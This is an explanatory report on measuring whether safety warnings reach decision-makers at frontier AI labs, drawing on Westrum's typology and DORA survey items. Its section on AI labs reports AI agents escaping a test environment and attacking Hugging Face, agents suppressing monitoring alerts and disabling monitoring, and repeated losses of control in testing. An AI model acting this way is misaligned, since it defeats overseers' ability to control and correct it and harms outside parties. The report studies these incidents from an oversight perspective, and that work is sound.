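# Measuring whether safety warnings reach decision-makers at frontier AI developers

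## What does it mean for a warning to reach a decision-maker?

Safety culture surveys ask staff how their workplace handles risk, mistakes and bad news. Hospitals have used them since at least 2000, and software companies use a shorter set of questions about how information moves between people. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, the people who test a model or run its safeguards often learn that something is wrong before the people who decide whether to train, use or release it. A survey could in principle show whether that knowledge reaches the decision-makers. No published study appears to have validated one for this purpose at such a company, so the evidence has to come from other industries, and each step in applying it to AI developers needs its own argument.

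### Who decides, and about what

Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets a legal threshold based on computing power. The threshold is more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Most of the act's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

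The decisions that matter here are whether to start a training run, whether to let staff use a new model inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to pause. Internal use is included because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, describes how AI systems used heavily within AI companies might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to also cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

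Few people make these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the assessment and the internal feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that shares in the company's oversight. They need the approval of the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

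A decision-maker is a person or body with the power to stop, delay or change training, internal use or release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so a warning that goes no further than the group has not reached a decision-maker, unless a member also holds that power in another role. Whether a warning has reached a decision-maker also depends on when it arrives. Anthropic's board has this power, but it ordinarily receives staff criticism of a risk assessment after the chief executive and the officer have approved the assessment.

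### One warning, five stages

In *Getting information flow*, a talk at a Canadian transport safety summit, the sociologist Ron Westrum (2016) defined information flow as moving information from the people in an organisation who have it to the people who need it. For a safety warning, this takes five stages: someone notices a problem, that person voices it, colleagues pass it on with its meaning intact, someone with authority receives it, and the recipient answers with a reason. Westrum does not lay out this sequence, but the accidents in the talk fit it well. Those cases were picked to make a point and told in hindsight, and they don't show how often each stage fails.

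In an invented example, a test engineer at an AI lab evaluates whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model succeeds in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%, which is below the 8% at which the lab requires extra safeguards. The engineer then reads the logs and finds that in 70 attempts the test machine froze before the model could do anything, and the scoring program counted all 70 as failures. Without them, the model succeeded in 12 of 130 attempts, or about 9%.

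Someone has to notice a problem before a warning about it can reach a decision-maker. Nobody had asked her to read the logs, and the summary page looked fine. Westrum describes a similar case, the ozone hole. An American satellite had detected the thinning over Antarctica, but a computer on the ground removed the readings, so the scientists who relied on it believed there was nothing to see. In Westrum's opinion, staff report faint signals only if they feel aligned with management, have or can get the expertise to judge what they see, and feel able to speak up.

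Someone has to **voice** the warning. A person who notices a problem may keep quiet because the release is nine days off, a friend wrote the scoring program, and she may have misread the logs. In Westrum's account, a British team in Antarctica withheld its own ozone measurements for three years for fear of looking stupid. People may also voice a concern in the wrong place. After a near miss between American helicopters and fighter jets over Iraq in 1992, soldiers and airmen discussed it in a bar, but nobody called to report it because nobody knew whose job that was. In a similar encounter two years later, fighter jets shot down two Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers name one owner for each risk, so that employees would at least know whom to call.

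A warning has to be passed on intact. Suppose the engineer writes to her manager that the true figure may be above the lab's threshold. In the weekly summary, the manager writes only that some runs hit infrastructure problems and that a rerun is planned. The summary is true, but it omits the warning about the threshold. Westrum tells a similar story about the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had a 17-foot seawall. The expert Kunihiko Shimazaki thought a tsunami might reach 50 feet, but committees edited that opinion out of their reports. The 2011 wave was about 40 feet high.

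A warning is **received** when someone who can still change the decision has taken it in. Putting a copy in a shared folder is not enough. Westrum cites the inquiries into Jimmy Savile, a television presenter and serial sexual abuser. Lower-ranking staff in British hospitals often knew about his crimes, but management never found out. Westrum argues that no one at the top wanted to hear about them.

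A warning is **answered** when the decision-maker says what will happen and why. After an ejection seat had killed 13 pilots, Colonel Jack Broughton, an American squadron commander, told a three-star general that the squadron would not fly unless the general took personal responsibility for the next death. The general gave in, and the seat was changed. In a healthy organisation, nobody should have to risk their career to get an answer. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in a report on aviation hazards, reproduces a list of traits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of which is that employees learn what was done about their concerns.

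The reply also lets the engineer check whether her warning arrived intact, which she couldn't tell without one. If the chief executive writes back that a rerun after launch will take care of the infrastructure problem, she can see that her point was lost on the way up and try again.

### What makes a message usable

Westrum describes information flow as good when the information responds to what the receiver needs to know, is timely, and comes in a form the receiver can easily digest. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, uses the same three criteria. In the 2016 talk, Westrum added that the information's "bill of lading" should be intact. A bill of lading is the shipping document that lists a cargo, so Westrum presumably meant that a message should travel with a record of what it contains and where it came from.

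This rules out forwarding the raw logs, because the chief executive needs to know whether the model is over the line. The engineer could answer that with "Probably 9%, and our line is 8%; a rerun takes two days", provided the message arrives before the release. The criteria conflict somewhat, however, because executives want short messages, and the manager's summary lost the point through shortening. Attaching the counts (200 attempts, 70 frozen, 12 successes) adds little length and lets anyone along the chain recalculate the percentage.

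### Overruled and unheard

Suppose the chief executive reads the engineer's sentence and releases the model anyway, explaining that the lab has already switched on the extra safeguards. The engineer may think this is a mistake, but her warning reached a person with authority who weighed it, and she knows the reason for the decision. Now suppose senior staff see only the manager's summary, and the lab postpones the launch because of a billing fault. The rerun happens during the delay and the safeguards go on, so the result is safer even though the warning never reached a decision-maker.

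Anyone who judges information flow by the final decision will therefore get both cases wrong. A survey that asks staff whether management acts on their concerns has the same problem, because a "no" could mean that management heard the concern and rejected it or that management never heard it. Even when information flows well, executives can still choose to take a large risk.

Being overruled with a reason and getting no answer may also affect an engineer's next warning differently. Westrum quotes the physicist Enrico Fermi on the "will to think", the belief that something will happen because of one's thought. An engineer who is given a reason can keep that belief, at least for a while, but it seems less likely to survive repeated silence.

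### Culture, climate and psychological safety

Researchers use several related terms, inconsistently, for the conditions that affect whether a warning reaches a decision-maker. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* reports over 51 distinct definitions of safety culture.

Safety culture here means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk. The National Academies use the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's account of culture, which has three levels: visible things such as dress codes and rewards, stated beliefs, and shared assumptions that members take so much for granted that they cannot easily put them into words. Questionnaires are poorly suited to uncovering those assumptions, so the National Academies hold that surveys can represent culture only at a surface level and at one moment.

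Most surveys capture safety climate, which is what staff say about safety priorities at a given time. In *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006) preferred the word "climate" for their widely used hospital survey. They called one person's attitude an opinion and the pooled attitudes of everyone in a clinical area its climate. Climate can be very local. About one in five of their respondents found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some clinical areas to half in others. An average for a whole AI lab could therefore hide a testing team that has stopped speaking up.

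Psychological safety is narrower. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined it as a belief, shared by the members of a team, that the team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members are confident that colleagues will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. A team whose members get on well can still lack it, because a close-knit group can suppress disagreement, as the website Psych Safety points out in its summary of the paper. Psychological safety bears most directly on whether the engineer voices her doubt. Even if she trusted her team completely and told her manager within the hour, the warning could still be lost two levels up.

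### What "validated" means

In the theory of testing, validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The same questionnaire can have good support for one use and none for another, though people often call a survey validated as if that covered every use. DORA's description of its survey questions on culture as "highly valid and reliable" therefore raises the question of which interpretations and uses the evidence supports.

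The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes reliability as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the procedure. A survey can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If six questions about bad news all mostly measure whether people like their manager, the answers will agree with one another but reveal little about warnings. Sexton and colleagues reported strong reliability across 10,843 health workers, but stated in the same paper that they had not analysed construct validity, meaning evidence that the questions capture the unobserved quality they are meant to measure.

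Using a survey for a new purpose can go wrong even within one organisation. In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration's aviation safety office surveyed its staff with a popular questionnaire about general workplace culture. The National Academies judged that drawing conclusions about safety culture from the results required "a considerable inferential leap", and the office switched to questions about safety the following year.

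Suppose researchers show that hospital wards with higher scores have fewer infections. That would support using the scores to find wards that need help. An AI lab's board would be relying on several further claims if it read a high score as a sign that warnings reach it. Engineers would have to understand the questions much as nurses do. The questions would have to cover what happens above the team, where the manager's summary went astray. Staff would have to answer frankly about an employer whose reputation, and perhaps share price, is at stake. And more warnings would have to reach the board at labs with higher scores. Evidence for one of these claims does not make up for a lack of evidence for another, and infection rates are not direct evidence for any of them.

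## What is known about how warnings travel at AI labs?

Outsiders usually learn of a warning inside an AI lab when a message leaks, a state sues or somebody resigns. The best-documented case, from OpenAI in 2026, is less clear-cut than the headlines about it. A few organisations have looked for more general evidence by surveying lab staff or rating what the companies publish.

### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

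In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

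Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed "top executives" that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during such tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article (2026).

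It matters who those executives were, because not every executive can stop or change a test. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports OpenAI staff as saying that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. This doesn't show who received the emails. The summary also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

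The Times wrote that the executives ignored the two employees, but it also reported that the executives wrote back with a reason. The employees apparently raised the problem without going through a chain of managers who could have blurred the message. If one of the executives could have halted the tests, the warning reached a decision-maker and was overruled. The best-known failure of a warning at an AI lab would then be a failure of priorities, and OpenAI might score fairly well on it in a survey of information flow.

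On a less charitable reading, the executives may have received the emails without understanding the warning. The reported answer is about the release schedule, and an executive could send it without having understood what the monitoring would miss. Someone who had understood this might have argued that the existing monitoring was good enough or that the risk was worth taking, but the reported answer contains neither argument.

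The Times viewed the messages, which is much better evidence than memory, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the two employees, who may not have known of every change. Their concern looks justified in hindsight, because OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. But better monitoring might only have shortened the attack, and nobody has shown that it would have kept the agents inside the test environment.

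Independent security researchers described a similar experience. They told the Times that they had found bugs exposing employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have let them see the company's code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately.

### What the states allege

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He calls the company a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. In the complaint, the state attributes the attack to "an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

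The most relevant allegation about warnings is that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. If OpenAI missed the signs, the failure came at the first stage, because nobody noticed them, and the remedy would be better monitoring or more people reading logs. If OpenAI ignored them, somebody knew and either kept quiet or told a person who did nothing. The state can argue that the company was careless without establishing which happened, but anyone trying to measure information flow needs to distinguish the two.

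The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. By that account, the subpoenas had produced no internal OpenAI messages by the time the state sued. If the lawsuit eventually makes such messages public, it would be the richest source yet on who knew what at an AI lab, though lawyers on both sides would have selected the messages to help win their case.

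OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own systems left test environments and attacked outside computers, which supports OpenAI's point about other labs.

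Two more facts from the California case concern the first stage. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the closest the public record comes to a count, but it is a count of incidents, and one would still need to find out who noticed each one, whom they told and what response they got. Boone also says that in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. In Westrum's ozone case, a computer program discarded odd readings because of how people had set it up, whereas here the monitored agents could suppress the alerts. Employees cannot pass on an alert that never appeared, and asking them how freely they speak up would not reveal that alerts were missing.

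In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT while marketing it to the public, including children. This is a more serious accusation than overlooking warnings, because suppressing a warning implies that someone understood it and acted to stop it. The accusation comes from a press release announcing a lawsuit, and it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than the testing of unreleased models.

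### Earlier complaints at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Several former employees were not surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the story, reports that the concerns were about access to the company's code, research documents and internal tools. It also notes that OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it keeps sensitive systems protected.

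Four years of similar complaints could mean that nobody answered the first ones, or that the company fixed some problems while rapid growth created others. Five people's recollections aren't enough to show which is true, and the former employees most likely to talk to a reporter are probably those who feel that events have proved them right.

How much former employees can say publicly has also changed. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to disparage the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the agreements lasted for life. Such agreements do not directly stop anyone from warning a manager, but they do limit the public record, so there may have been many more early cases than outsiders know about. Also in 2024, current and former lab staff published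 the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

### Staff who speak in public

By autumn 2026 some staff were publicly criticising their employers while still working for them. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic do understand the danger but race to be first because they believe no rival would be as responsible (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

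If Coxon is right about Anthropic, better information flow would do little to fix the problem that made him leave, because the people there already know about it. Two colleagues who stayed at the company supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human aims. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

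Two months later, staff at both companies gave a rather different picture of their leaders to the news site Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

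That last complaint seems to conflict with what Marks wrote in September: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both could be true, since Marks may have meant senior researchers and the Axios sources chief executives. Or the sources may have mistaken disagreement for ignorance. One could start to test these explanations by asking people at every level of a company the same questions about the same risk, which journalists relying on confidential sources cannot do.

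OpenAI and Anthropic responded to Axios but did not address whether their executives are out of touch. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that Anthropic may hold back even when doing so hurts the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better.

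Executives at AI labs have plainly heard the general warnings about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written an essay about slowing the pace of development, and Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. But an executive can believe that AI might end civilisation and still not know that last week's test counted 70 frozen machines as failures. Resignation letters and leaks to journalists are mostly about the general danger. Far less is known about the narrower, duller warnings that concern a particular training run or release.

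One public warning had a visible effect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, partly in response to such concerns, Nolan reports. The pause was limited, and OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. The letter also reached executives through the public and had many signatories, so it is weak evidence of what happens when an engineer writes to a manager alone.

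### What outsiders have measured

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, worked with Coventry University to develop the closest thing to a survey of warnings at AI labs. AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional second part takes another ten. The survey covers awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them.

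Those topics cover the start of a warning's path quite well and touch on its end. AIWI lists no topic about the middle, where colleagues may or may not pass a message on with its meaning intact. AIWI also says that it does not compare or rank companies, that every question is optional, and that respondents need not name their employer. These choices make sense if the aim is to get nervous people to answer, but they make it hard to produce an estimate for any one lab.

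An anonymous survey open to anyone with the link needs some way to keep out people who don't work at an AI lab. AIWI describes four checks:

- The route by which someone arrives at the survey gives a first indication of who they are.
- AIWI looks at how people complete the survey and whether they move through it in inconsistent ways.
- Some questions ask about trivial details that only someone inside these organisations would know.
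- After collection, AIWI removes answers that contradict one another in ways that suggest bad faith.

These checks should catch casual impostors. They would be weaker against a former employee with a grudge or a loyal employee who wants the company to look good, since both know the trivia. AIWI promises respondents "no metadata collection", but its description of the identity checks says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may mean only harmless timing data, but AI researchers are likely to notice the inconsistency.

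AIWI plans to publish a report on the results, and has meanwhile released a few findings from earlier interviews and an anonymous survey of insiders. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share of the employees and contractors interviewed did not know of or did not understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that using it would achieve nothing, or would even be a trap. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and a former insider said managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken the training on those procedures.

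These details are useful for writing survey questions. For instance, they suggest that a question about fear of dismissal would miss what some employees worry about. They don't show how common the worries are, because "a large share" is imprecise and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are unlikely to be typical of their company.

AIWI also rates six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. A company meets the lowest level if it discloses that it has a policy, the second if it publishes the policy, and the third if it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice. All six met the lowest level, only OpenAI met the second, and none met the third. The ratings are undated, and a company could improve its rating just by posting a document online. OpenAI posted its policy after the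 revelations about its non-disparagement terms, so its higher rating partly reflects that scandal.

AIWI states that its ratings do not assess the content of a policy, a company's culture or its past treatment of people who spoke up. These factors matter more for this report than what the ratings cover. A lab with a published policy and staff who are afraid to speak up would outrank a lab with a private policy and a chief executive who answers staff emails. AIWI itself warns that an adverse culture can circumvent even a strong policy.

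The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has had the same problem with its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on whistleblowing among other things. According to AIWI, one edition of the index said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their whistleblowing policies, which made a neutral assessment extremely challenging, and called on companies to publish them. When a company has not published its policy, a low grade does not necessarily mean that its whistleblowing system is poor.

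A December 2025 study also assessed risk culture when it scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which suggests that most companies had committed to little on the subject in writing. But the scores don't show whether engineers at any of these companies speak up. A company could raise its score by adding a page about encouraging staff to voice concerns, even if the test engineer's manager went on shortening her messages.

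### Why none of this gives a rate

A board that wanted to know how well warnings travel would want something like the proportion of staff's warnings last year that reached someone who could act on them in time. News stories can't supply that proportion, however many there are. Suppose staff at one lab have 500 warnings in a year and 25 never arrive, while staff at another have 40 and 24 never arrive. If journalists hear about one lost warning in 12, each lab gets about two bad stories, so the two look the same from outside even though the first loses 5% of its warnings and the second loses 60%.

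The real filter is surely less uniform than one in 12. The two OpenAI emails became news because an attack followed. If the tests had passed without incident, the emails would have been ordinary office correspondence, and we can't tell how many similar emails led an executive to add monitoring or turned out to be mistaken. Warnings that worked are seldom reported. So the known cases cannot show that OpenAI handles warnings worse than its rivals do, even though most of the cases concern OpenAI. It may have more failures, more people willing to talk, or more reporters covering it.

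The filter also makes failures at some stages more visible than others. A lost warning can become public only if somebody knows it was lost. The OpenAI employees knew because they wrote the emails and read the replies. But when a manager's summary omits the crucial point, the engineer thinks she has reported it and the chief executive thinks there was nothing to report, so neither knows that a warning was lost. Public cases will therefore tend to involve brave employees and unresponsive executives, while warnings lost between them could be more common without anyone inside or outside the lab knowing.

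Companies could publish better evidence. To reach the highest level of AIWI's ratings, a company must publish the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, the share of people who left after making a report, and survey results on whether staff know and trust the system. Publishing statistics on whistleblowing cases is fairly common in the Netherlands, where 54% of the 70 firms in a 2024 study did so. The number of reports would need careful interpretation because, as AIWI notes, few reports do not necessarily mean few problems. In a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American firms, firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines.

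Even complete figures of this kind would cover only some warnings. Whistleblowing channels exist mainly for misconduct, and staff often try something less formal first. According to the 2021 report of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisation, which included telling a manager. The two OpenAI employees wrote straight to executives. The engineer in the invented example would message her manager about the frozen machines and probably wouldn't think of it as whistleblowing.

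## How do six survey questions turn Westrum's typology into a score?

A survey about everyday communication might at least detect the conditions that determine what happens to a message like the engineer's. DORA's survey of this kind has only six statements, based on a typology of organisations that Westrum presented at a World Bank conference in 1988. Software researchers turned the typology into a questionnaire about 25 years later.

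### Three types and six contrasts

Westrum (2004), in *A typology of organisational cultures*, argued that leaders shape a culture through their preoccupations, because staff notice what leaders reward and punish, and adjust. If leaders care most about their own power and glory, the culture becomes pathological, and people hoard information or use it as a weapon. In 2003, for example, the chief actuary of Medicare, the American public health insurer, was threatened with dismissal by his superior if he talked about cost estimates he had produced that disturbed the administration.

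A bureaucratic culture comes from a preoccupation with rules, positions and departmental turf. Information moves through the standard channels, which may be too slow or may not exist. On 11 September 2001, New York's police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse, but did not tell the firefighters inside.

In a generative culture, leaders care most about the mission, and people get information to whoever needs it by whatever route works. Westrum cites a Massachusetts hospital where a urologist noticed that two men with prostate cancer had earlier received negative biopsy results. The hospital rechecked 279 biopsies and found 20 errors. It then reported the problem to the state, announced an outside audit of about 6,000 more biopsies and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

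The typology compares the three types on six points, which DORA reproduces in nearly the original wording:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibilities | Shirked | Narrow | Shared, along with risks |
| Bridging between groups | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Failure leads to | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
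| Novelty | Crushed | Leads to problems | Implemented |

"Messengers" are people who bring bad news, and "training" them means encouraging them to bring more of it so that the organisation can act. Nobody punished the engineer at the AI lab, but her warning went no further than her manager, so she is a neglected messenger.

### Why information flow?

Westrum based the typology on information flow partly because failures to pass on information figure in many major accidents. He also thought information flow indicated what the rest of a culture was like, since the conditions that let information move tend to favour cooperation, problem-solving and new ideas.

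Westrum thought the marker was imperfect because some organisations perform well without being generative, thanks to a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader. He also wrote that good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are, and that safety may not be the most important one. An AI lab whose staff all work together to release a model before a rival could therefore be generative in his sense.

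The evidence for the typology was mostly case studies. Westrum had earlier studied how medicine came to recognise child abuse, and found that radiologists who spotted it early often did little because they had little influence outside the hospital. He later wrote a history of China Lake, an inventive naval weapons laboratory. The 2004 paper adds a well-run destroyer, an airline, and the Canadian blood authorities' slow response to HIV. But almost any disaster can be explained in terms of information, and Westrum asked whether he was only relabelling events that people already understood. He answered that many cases fit, but that systematic tests were rare and there was little proof that information flow creates safety.

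In a 2014 paper, he explained why a generative culture should move information better. IT Revolution's *Westrum’s Organizational Model in Technology Organizations* (2021), an adapted chapter of the book *Accelerate* by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, lists three mechanisms:

- People collaborate more effectively and trust one another more, both across the organisation and up and down the hierarchy.
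- The emphasis on the mission lets them put aside personal and departmental issues.
- Hierarchy matters less, which Westrum calls a "level playing field".

The third would probably have helped the engineer most. If rank had mattered less at her lab, she might have written to the chief executive herself, with the counts attached.

### Writing the six statements

In 2004, Westrum wanted dimensions of culture clear enough for people to place their own organisation on them, because otherwise culture would become "an arcane matter that can only be measured by questionnaire". He accepted that some questionnaires were useful, including one on flight crews' attitudes.

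Software researchers soon wrote survey questions for Westrum's typology. They were studying DevOps, a movement to get the people who write software and the people who run it to work together. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) used the typology to measure culture in a survey of more than 9,200 technical professionals. Of these, 83% were practitioners such as engineers and administrators, and only 3% were top executives. This line of research became DORA, now part of Google.

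Forsgren and Humble (2016), in *What We Learned from the 2016 State of DevOps Report*, said the team wrote the items by turning only the generative column of the typology into strong, clear statements, because respondents have to be able to agree or disagree strongly. The team usually has 20 or 30 people sort draft statements into piles by theme, to check that others group them as the researchers do. After collecting the answers, it uses statistical tests to find items that don't fit with the rest.

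The current items appear below beside the parts of the typology they seem to draw on.

| | DORA's statement | Closest contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "On my team, information is actively sought." | None in particular |
| 2 | "Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news." | Messengers |
| 3 | "On my team, responsibilities are shared." | Responsibilities |
| 4 | "On my team, cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded." | Cooperation and bridging |
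| 5 | "On my team, failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system." | Failure |
| 6 | "On my team, new ideas are welcomed." | Novelty |

Respondents see the six statements together, without a title, and rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 meaning neither agree nor disagree. The score is the average of the six ratings. DORA advises against making more than minor changes to the wording, because larger changes could alter the statistical properties.

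The second statement departs from the typology in a way that matters for warnings. Westrum's generative organisation trains its messengers, but the statement covers only whether they escape punishment. Messengers in a bureaucratic organisation also escape punishment, because people neglect them, so the engineer could truthfully give this item a 7 even though her warning was lost. None of the six statements covers rank, so the survey does not measure the level playing field described in the 2014 paper, except perhaps indirectly.

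According to the Open Practice Library's *Westrums Cultural Typology Assessment*, an older version asked about two things at once, whether "failures are learning opportunities, and messengers of them are not punished". Someone whose team learns from its failures but punishes whoever reports them has no good answer to that, and a 4 from such a person looks the same as a 4 from someone with no opinion. Statistical tests can't separate the two halves, because each person gives a single answer to both. In the 2016 talk, Forsgren explained that a group of questions about how teams hear of failures had turned out to measure two things, hearing from one's own systems and hearing from outsiders such as customers. The researchers could separate those only because they had asked about them in different questions.

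The older version also had a separate statement that failure causes enquiry, so two items covered failure, and one of them also covered messengers. The current version gives messengers their own item, which is clearly better for studying warnings. But if a lab switched versions between surveys, its score could change even if nothing in the lab had changed.

Five of the current statements begin with "On my team", which draws respondents' attention to their team rather than to the executives who decide on a release. In DORA's *Survey Questions* for its Core Model, the part of its research meant to last, all six statements are about "my organization". DORA's *Survey Questions* for the 2025 report omits all six. The closest replacement is about how much the team encourages or discourages curiosity and asking questions. DORA adds and drops topics every year, so the omission doesn't necessarily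 mean that the items failed. Because the wording has varied, anyone quoting a "Westrum score" should say which wording produced it.

### Do the six answers belong together?

Averaging the answers makes sense only if all six reflect roughly the same underlying quality. Forsgren compares this to a Venn diagram of five or six overlapping circles, with that quality, called the construct, in the middle. Researchers commonly check the overlap with two statistics, Cronbach's alpha and average variance extracted.

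Cronbach's alpha is a measure of reliability. Researchers can calculate it from the correlations between pairs of items, as *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams* (2018) notes. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, its standardised form is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

With six items and an average correlation of 0.28, alpha is 1.68 / 2.4, or 0.70. At an average correlation of 0.60, it is 0.90. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so twelve items with an average correlation of 0.28 give an alpha of 0.82. A high alpha can therefore come from asking many loosely related questions, or from asking the same question six times in different words.

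Average variance extracted, or AVE, starts from the loading of each item, which is its correlation with the construct. The square of a loading (λ) is the share of the variation in that item's answers that the construct accounts for, and AVE is the average of those squares:

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k

An AVE of 0.50 or more means that the construct explains at least half of the variation in its items. *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (2024) calls this level desirable. Such thresholds are conventions, and researchers make exceptions to them. The same study kept a scale whose alpha was below the study's minimum of 0.60, partly because other researchers had used the scale widely.

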